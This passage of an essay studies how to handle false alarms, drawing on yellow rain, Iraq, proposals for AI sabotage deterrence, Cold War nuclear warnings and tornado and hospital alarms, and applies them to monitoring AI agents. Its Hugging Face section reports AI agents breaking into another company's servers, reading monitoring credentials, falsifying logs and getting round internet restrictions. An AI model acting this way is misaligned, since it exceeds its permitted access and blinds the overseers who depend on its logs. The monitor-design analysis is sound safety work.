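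The theory would also be hard for politicians to follow. A president would have to suspend a treaty with a rival while believing the rival had kept it, and explain to the public why this was necessary.

### Yellow rain, 1981

On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence that fungal poisons were being used as weapons in Southeast Asia. The US government blamed the Soviet Union and its allies. Such attacks would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Hmong refugees from Laos had described a yellow substance falling from aircraft, followed by sickness and death, and a US laboratory had found the poisons on vegetation from Cambodia.

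The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. They concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in large swarms. In *Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses* (1987), Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson used declassified documents to show that government laboratories had failed to confirm the early results and that American investigators in Thailand could not corroborate the refugees' accounts. This was probably a false alarm, but the American government never withdrew the accusation, and some researchers still defend it.

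If the accusation was a false alarm, the mistake was to accuse a state before checking what the samples would have looked like without an attack. Analysts needed to test ordinary leaves from the same forests and have other laboratories repeat the tests. No country launched a military strike in response, but the Reagan administration cited the accusation when it argued for producing new chemical weapons. The Convention had no inspectorate that could settle the dispute.

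The yellow rain case is a fairly good parallel for AI verification because the accuser hadn't thought of a harmless lookalike, bee droppings. The parallel is weaker in other ways, because a verifier with agreed instruments would at least have records that both sides could examine. The bees also weren't evidence of Soviet good faith, since a state can be innocent of one charge while committing a worse violation. The Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale through a secret programme, which defectors later helped to expose.

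### Iraq, 2002–03

In October 2002, an American National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November and visited hundreds of sites. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy, but no stockpiles of banned weapons. On 7 March 2003, the head of the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

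The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant chemical or biological stockpiles. In 2005 a presidential commission found that the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons. Their claims about biological weapons had relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose account was false.

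An earlier miss helps explain the false alarm. As Baker recounts, Iraq had come close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, and the discovery led governments to greatly strengthen inspections. Officials in 2002 therefore had good reason to start with a strong suspicion, but they gave too little weight to what the inspectors didn't find. Suppose they began with a 90 per cent probability that Iraq had the weapons, and that inspectors would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding some if it did. When the inspectors found none, the probability should have fallen to about 47 per cent.

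The war killed about 4,500 American soldiers, and the Iraq Body Count project has recorded well over 100,000 civilian deaths from violence. It also made later accusations harder to act on. The Iraq war was a prominent topic in the August 2013 debate in which the British House of Commons voted against military action over a chemical attack in Syria.

Iraq is a weak example of a verifier's false alarm, because the international inspectors were largely right and national leaders overruled them. Historians also disagree about how far the intelligence caused the decision to invade, since some officials wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons. The case is better evidence about the last step, deciding whether to accuse or punish, when a government has already made up its mind about a rival and receives evidence to the contrary. Even with an excellent detector, an AI verifier can't prevent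 a government from disregarding that evidence.

### Sabotage and strikes on suspicion

Some proposals would let states stop a suspected AI project by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed that states deter rivals from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage their projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference with training, and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres.

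Scher and colleagues want a treaty instead of MAIM, but their coalition could also end up using force. It would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to other means of disrupting or impeding a project. A treaty at least gives the accused state a procedure to follow, whereas under MAIM each rival does its own detecting, judging and punishing.

The deterrence condition still applies, because a state gains less from restraint if rivals are likely to sabotage its data centres anyway. The joining condition doesn't apply. States don't join MAIM, so they can't leave it if they are attacked by mistake. A state can protect itself by hiding and fortifying its data centres, but this will make it look guiltier.

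In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that rivals can't see AI progress clearly enough and that no obvious line separates acceptable projects from unacceptable ones. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or fail to attack a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that, in essence, AI companies are easy to spy on and deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear lines. The original proposal also recommends more transparency about data centres and a clear, agreed order of escalation.

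The reply is convincing for the largest American companies, which employ thousands of people and have leaked before, but less so for a secret military project, the kind a rival would most want to stop. Spies may also learn that a company is training a huge model without learning what the model will be able to do.

A state is more likely to attack a harmless project by mistake when it fears a larger loss from missing a dangerous one. Under the cost rule for setting an alarm threshold, a state that thought missing a dangerous project was 20 times as bad as attacking a harmless one should attack once the probability of danger passed 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Of the attacks made right at that threshold, about 20 in every 21 would hit harmless projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that states have a reason to start a preventive war before a rival builds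 artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task, if they believe the first to build it could dominate everyone else. The reason is especially strong if the rival can't credibly promise not to dominate them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would necessarily bring such dominance. If they are right, states that expect dominance overestimate how bad a miss would be and will attack on weaker evidence than they should. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still allow that carefully designed deterrence might be a safer alternative to racing.

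Covert sabotage also destroys the means of correcting errors. An attacker that corrupts a training run may never learn whether the run was dangerous. The victim may not know that anyone attacked it, so it can't object, and no outsider can calculate the false-positive rate.

It also creates a new kind of false alarm on the victim's side. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. If a state had 40 large runs a year and 5 per cent failed without explanation, it could blame a rival for two failures a year. Misbehaving AI agents could cause similar suspicions. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal, Australia was able to identify the company responsible, but a government that expected sabotage from a hostile state might retaliate before finding out who was responsible.

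### Automatic and graduated penalties

The parties could make a penalty automatic, so that a finding of guilt triggers it unless somebody stops it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran came close to this. If one participant complained of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters on the Council couldn't stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

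Automatic penalties raise *d* because a cheat's allies can't easily block them, but they also raise *f* because penalties against an innocent state are hard to stop too. They suit violations that leave little room for dispute, such as expelling inspectors, much better than violations inferred from a classifier's output about what some chips were doing.

Graduated penalties start small and increase if the violation continues. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that they were common in communities that had long managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation. A first offence might bring only a small fine, which an honest person who had made a mistake could pay without resentment. The communities Ostrom studied could usually see what their neighbours were doing and could survive one person's cheating. States may not be able to do the same with AI.

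In a simple calculation, graduated penalties are harder on honest states than a single penalty. The calculation uses the same bell curves as before, with a gain from cheating of 10 and a maximum penalty of 30. A single penalty of 30 at a strict threshold deters cheating, and an honest state loses about 0.01 a year on average. A two-step system could impose a penalty of 3.5 at a threshold with a 3 per cent false-positive rate, and a penalty of 30 at a threshold with a 0.01 per cent rate. It would deter cheating about equally well, but honest states would lose about 0.11 because the mild penalty would hit so many of them.

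The calculation assumes that all the evidence arrives at once, so it leaves out the main reason to prefer the two-step system, which is that investigators could learn a great deal between a mild penalty and a severe one. Mild penalties are also easier to reverse.

Waiting for that evidence has a cost of its own. Suppose an inquiry takes three months and would prevent 90 per cent of mistaken penalties. Waiting is better if

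probability of violation × 3 × monthly harm of a continuing violation < probability of innocence × 0.9 × harm of a mistaken penalty.

If the probability of a violation is 20 per cent, the parties should act only if a month of violation does more than 1.2 times as much harm as punishing an innocent state. At 80 per cent, they should act if it does more than about a thirteenth as much harm. The same evidence could justify a trade sanction but not a missile strike, because a mistaken sanction may do only modest harm, while a mistaken strike kills people and perhaps starts a war.

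Waiting may also do sudden harm if a forbidden training run finishes before the inquiry does. Pausing the suspect job is a good candidate for an automatic measure because the operator can save the job's progress and resume it later, but a pause works only if the operator complies or the verifier can control the chips.

The regime could repay states it punished by mistake. Rizzolli and Stanca cite work by Fon and Schaefer which found that compensation can partly offset the effect of wrongful convictions on deterrence. If a regime wrongly punished 25 per cent of its honest members each year, later cleared four-fifths of them and repaid them in full, the effective rate of wrongful punishment would be 5 per cent. The smallest penalty that deters cheating would fall from 40 to 22, provided the regime never repaid a cheat. Repayment works for fines, frozen assets and idle chips. A company that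 lost six months to its competitors would be much harder to compensate, and so would a state whose engineers had died in an attack on a data centre.

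## Responding to an accident warning when time is short

Investigating a suspected treaty violation can take months, but people who receive a warning of an accident may have only minutes or hours. Their position is easier in one way, because they often face no adversary and can act on a mistaken warning without accusing anyone of cheating.

False alarms about accidents can lead people to take drastic action when nothing is wrong, or to ignore a real alarm because they have heard so many false ones. Training people to react instantly makes them less likely to ignore a real alarm but more likely to act on a false one. The officers who watched for nuclear attack during the Cold War faced both risks with very little time to think, and many of their records are now public.

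### Four nuclear alarms

Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated how long an American president would have to decide how to respond to a Soviet attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Marsh subtracted the time for detection, consultation and carrying out a launch order, which left the president 13.5 to 20.5 minutes. For a missile fired from a submarine, the president would have two and a half minutes at best, and possibly none.

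On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion.

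Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter. According to Brown, officers at two other command posts noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the sensors. The screens showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. The officers established in under six minutes that the alarm was false. Ten fighters still took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

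The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles from submarines and then, 18 seconds later, many more. Within two minutes the command had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) says officers soon disbelieved the screens because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The alarm still took about half an hour to end.

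The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff couldn't see what they were sending.

Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles appeared again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a program installed after the first alarm to block the false messages failed.

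On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile, and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like the flame of a rocket. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to advise his superiors. He reported the warning as an error (Kahn, 2022, *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*). Petrov later explained that he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

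The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov alone with stopping a retaliatory launch. That is probably too strong, because he had no authority to order a launch and his superiors would presumably have looked for confirmation from the radars.

The last of the four alarms came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995. Scientists launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have reached Moscow in roughly ten minutes. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the radar crew had not received the notice. The alarm went to President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase before the rocket's path showed that it wasn't heading for Russia. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to a response.

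### Why surviving the alarms proves little

American officers handled warnings in three stages. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If the threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Marsh obtained these counts from NORAD:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
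|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The claim that the American system produced more than 20,000 false warnings between 1977 and 1984 seems to come from adding up conferences like these, most of which were not false alarms in any useful sense. Hart and Goldwater found that every routine conference from January 1979 to June 1980 followed either a real physical event that a sensor had picked up or a change to the sensors themselves.

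The counts don't show that the system became more or less reliable either. Marsh attributes the rise in possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The procedure for the next stage also changed. By 1985, NORAD's commander would probably have stopped at the first stage if the sensor site didn't confirm a launch, so an alarm like those of 1979 and 1980 might no longer have been counted.

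Computer faults caused only two of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. One of the others followed a Soviet training exercise in March 1980, when four missiles were fired and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, 1980). The other came in October 1979, when a radar mistook part of an old rocket, about to fall out of orbit, for a missile launched off the Oregon coast. Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, took the call at four in the morning. He said afterwards that it had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

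None of the six conferences led to a launch, but six cases are too few to show much about the risk. If each had carried an independent 39 per cent chance of leading to a launch, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of no launches. The real risk was presumably far lower, because the officers had good reasons at the time to doubt the warnings. Those reasons are the main evidence for a low risk, and the good outcome adds little to them. The historical record is also biased towards good outcomes, since a full nuclear war might have left nobody to write it.

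The American alarms also came when neither side expected an immediate attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models leaders who want evidence from both satellites and radars before they consider launching in calm times, but who may accept evidence from one type of sensor in a crisis. If that is right, how leaders responded to false alarms in calm years is weak evidence of how they would respond in a crisis. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American nuclear forces, made a similar criticism and added that officials would have been more nervous if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

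Leveson says that no false alarm ended in disaster because the warning systems were engineered very conservatively. The mistakes of 1979 and 1980 occurred in NORAD's computers, and the direct lines from the sensors exposed them, so the record supports this explanation for the direct lines but not for the computers.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented AI accident so far unfolded more slowly than a missile attack, but the company responsible took longer to recognise it. Agents built with OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July it announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were.

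In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) describes what followed. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected. On 19 July, while investigating what looked like a separate problem in its own systems, OpenAI began cancelling stolen passwords and keys. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some that belonged to Hugging Face, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

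Nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and OpenAI traced it to its agents partly by luck. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

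As that headline suggests, there had been earlier signs of trouble. Warning signs are much easier to pick out afterwards, so although it looks as if the staff had learned to ignore these, an outsider would need to know how many similar signs had come to nothing before deciding that the staff were careless.

OpenAI (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had a suitable detector but hadn't used it where the accident happened. The claim is only about detection, and the same safeguards might also have flagged hundreds of permitted attacks in a hacking exercise.

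Outside reviewers couldn't settle the question of delay. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents began after 13 July.

Other developers had missed accidents for longer. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that they dated back as far as April. The first incident presumably prompted the companies to search their old records, so a true alarm may be valuable partly because it leads developers to find accidents they had missed.

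A real accident can also produce a false accusation. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's account at first connected the wrong third party with the incident, and that the company corrected it on 30 July. Two weeks is a reasonable time to correct a public report, but it is a long time for a government deciding whether to retaliate.

### What stopping cost

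Several pauses in training followed. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) on models it was preparing for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

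In September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models when they had access to tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had got round internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The pause came either a few days or several weeks after the event that prompted it, depending on which report is right.

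Neither company appears to have published what the pauses cost. As a rough guide, if a developer left 50,000 chips idle and each was worth $2 an hour, it would lose $100,000 an hour, or about $34 million over two weeks. It would lose less if it used the chips for something else, and more if a competitor released a better model in the meantime. A two-week pause would cost as much as 336 one-hour pauses, so false alarms are far more affordable if somebody can clear them quickly.

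Long pauses may also discourage people from raising the alarm. An engineer who expects a doubtful warning to stop a colleague's work for two weeks has a reason to wait for better evidence.

All these pauses followed real incidents, so they can't show how often a developer stops work because of a false alarm. No developer appears to have published an account of a pause it later considered needless. Perhaps none has happened, but companies also have little reason to publicise one.

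### Do people stop listening?

Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause officers to ignore a real one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for it because about three-quarters of American ones are false, a share forecasters call the false-alarm ratio.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found more deaths and injuries where a larger share of warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. Shorter warning times increased casualties by about as much. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters couldn't reduce casualties simply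 by issuing warnings more readily or less readily.

Their data recorded casualties but not whether people had ignored the warnings. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people how they had responded to warnings. Those in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves, but their beliefs about the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. It is hard to see how people could react to a ratio they didn't know, so something else about those counties may explain part of the difference.

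A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such effect. Neither the local false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people would take protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act. Survey answers are weaker evidence than data on deaths, since people may claim to be more careful than they are. Still, the later studies together make a large cry-wolf effect among the public look doubtful.

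The effect is clearer among people who deal with alarms while doing other work. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students did a demanding computer task that alarms kept interrupting. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were real. About 90 per cent of the students responded to a share of the alarms that roughly matched the share that were real.

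Matching responses to reliability in this way is dangerous when the person can't tell which alarms are real. Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of dangerous AI sessions and a quarter of its alarms are real. An operator who answers a quarter of the alarms at random will catch, on average, only 22.5 per cent of the dangerous sessions. A test of the monitor alone would still show a detection rate of 90 per cent.

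Hospitals are the closest comparison to a team that watches AI agents all day. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent, but 187 per bed per day were audible. They checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 per cent of them false. A nurse looking after two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes, close to the rate that Rahman and Tajdari's detector would produce on two harmless chips if every flagged window counted as an alarm.

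Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded to alarms more slowly when they had heard, in the previous two hours, more alarms that needed no action. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but nurses who heard more alarms may simply have been busier.

Some patients have died after staff missed or silenced alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, counted 98 harmful events related to alarms between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Hospitals reported these events voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher.

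Fewer alarms may help. Whalen and colleagues (2014) described a trial on a heart ward at Boston Medical Center, where staff adjusted the monitors' limits so that minor changes no longer set off a sound. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, and the hospital found no resulting harm to patients. But the trial was short and covered only one ward, so it could easily have been too small to reveal a rare disaster.

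In June 1980, bomber crews responded to a second false alarm even though it came three days after the first, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Their orders didn't require anyone to believe the warning before starting the engines. Making the first response automatic can therefore help prevent people from learning to ignore warnings, as long as a mistaken response does little damage.

### Reversible first steps

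Starting a bomber's engines protected it from being destroyed on the ground, and the crew could switch them off again. Similarly, a developer could suspend a suspect agent, cut its network access and cancel its passwords while keeping a copy of its work.

Suppose a monitor raises 21 alarms a day, one of them real, and a reviewer needs 15 minutes to check each. If the monitor suspends each agent before the review, the 20 harmless sessions lose about five hours in total, and the dangerous agent stops at once. If a reviewer has to approve each suspension, no harmless session stops, but the dangerous agent continues for at least 15 minutes, and perhaps all night if nobody is on duty.

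With ten times as many alarms, the reviews would take more than 52 hours a day. The developer would need about seven reviewers to keep up. With fewer, suspended sessions would pile up and the stops would no longer be temporary.

Some steps that look reversible can do lasting harm. Stopping an agent that schedules operations in a hospital has consequences even if the pause lasts only an hour, so its owner needs a manual backup ready. Military precautions can also frighten the other side. In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert, raise their own and start a chain reaction. One official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Pausing a training run carries less of this risk because it is unlikely to look like preparation for war.

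### Independent confirmation

After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews, under most conditions. Marsh calculated how much protection a second type of sensor might give. She assumed one false alarm a year on average and asked how often a second, independent one would arrive within 27 minutes of the first, leaving enough overlap for a launch. The probability is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, so this would happen about once every 19,500 years on average.

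That figure holds only if the two sensors raise false alarms independently. If one false alarm in 1,000 came from a cause that affected both sensors, the expected wait would fall to about 950 years. In 1979, the simulated attack appeared on a display that was supposed to combine several sensors, so an officer who saw only that display would have thought the sensors all agreed.

Confirmation of an AI accident should come from records that the suspect agent can't change. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified logs and read credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool, so OpenAI's own records were a poor source of confirmation, and the victim's were better. A developer could arrange in advance for other companies to report suspicious traffic to a phone line that is staffed 24 hours a day.

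In Marsh's model, waiting for the second sensor's confirmation could use up all the time the president had to decide on a response to a submarine's missile. It therefore makes sense to take reversible steps without waiting for confirmation, but to require it for irreversible ones.

### Graded warnings

The three stages of conference let officers examine 999 possible threats without calling the president into a missile attack conference. Grading warnings can also help the people who receive them. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how well they followed the advice, but telling them the probability of frost improved both their compliance and their decisions.

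A monitor could likewise report a 5 per cent chance that an agent had left its permitted scope, instead of showing the same red light for every alarm. The percentages would have to be roughly right, and developers would need a long record of alarms to check them.

A staged response can also escalate through routine procedure. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference after every command post had decided that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explain that he wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening.

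Every stage of the response therefore needs an equally quick way to cancel it. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told the public that a ballistic missile was on its way and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had no cancellation message prepared.

### Incident channels between states

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of accidents that could cause nuclear war. In 1976 they agreed on standard messages for this purpose, which the National Security Archive first published in 2022. Standard messages save time and leave less room for an insult or a mistranslation.

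Agreements like these didn't prevent a quarrel in 1979. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read about the November alarm in the American press, and five days after it happened he wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply gratuitously insulting and was disturbed by how complacent his own side had become about false alerts. A short explanation on the first day would probably have done the United States less harm than the quarrel did.

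In the 1995 case, the notice reached Russia but not the radar crew. The planned American and Chinese channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way if a message reached a foreign ministry but not the engineers in a data centre who were trying to identify an intruder. The two governments could regularly test whether a message reaches the engineers and an answer comes back.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies and governments file plans in advance, stating what would trigger a response and what it would be, so that each knows roughly what to expect from the others. Mengesha also suggests that they post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act on their declared triggers. The bonds would discourage empty promises, but they could also punish an operator who correctly recognised a false alarm and didn't act.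 It would be safer to attach the bond to a reversible first step, such as suspending an agent or notifying the other parties.

A channel can suffer from the cry-wolf effect too. Mengesha warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. If either government sent a message about every minor incident, such as an AI agent logging in to the wrong website, the other would soon assign a junior official to read them. One solution is to separate routine notices, which need no response, from urgent requests for help, and to keep the urgent requests rare.

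### A public log of false alarms

Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false warnings caused by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such warnings happened perhaps two or three times a year. Without a record, nobody could check that estimate or see whether the failures were becoming more frequent. The faulty chip had already produced a six-second false warning on 28 May. NORAD began an investigation, but the fault was still there on 3 June, when it caused the first serious alarm.

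Similar mistakes can recur in another part of a system. After November 1979, NORAD banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning. Four months later, a simulated target at a new radar site not yet in operation was mistaken for a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). NORAD eventually built a separate facility for testing its software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the American government's auditors, the GAO. A shared log might have warned the people at the radar site that test data could get into the main system.

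Brown wanted the fixes made with "a minimum of publicity", because he feared that the incidents would weaken confidence in the American deterrent. AI companies also have reasons to keep incidents quiet, including lawsuits and competitors. A cheat, or a future AI model, could also use a detailed log to learn what the monitors miss. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation safety problems from pilots and others, removed the names and published the rest. Developers could do the same as a compromise, after a delay of some months and without the exact alarm thresholds.

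For each alarm, the log would need to record when the first signal arrived, when somebody recognised what it was, the action taken and the eventual finding. It would also need to give the number of sessions monitored, since readers can't calculate a false-positive rate without that number. The log should include alarms that an operator dismissed within seconds, because the warning of 28 May was dismissed that quickly.
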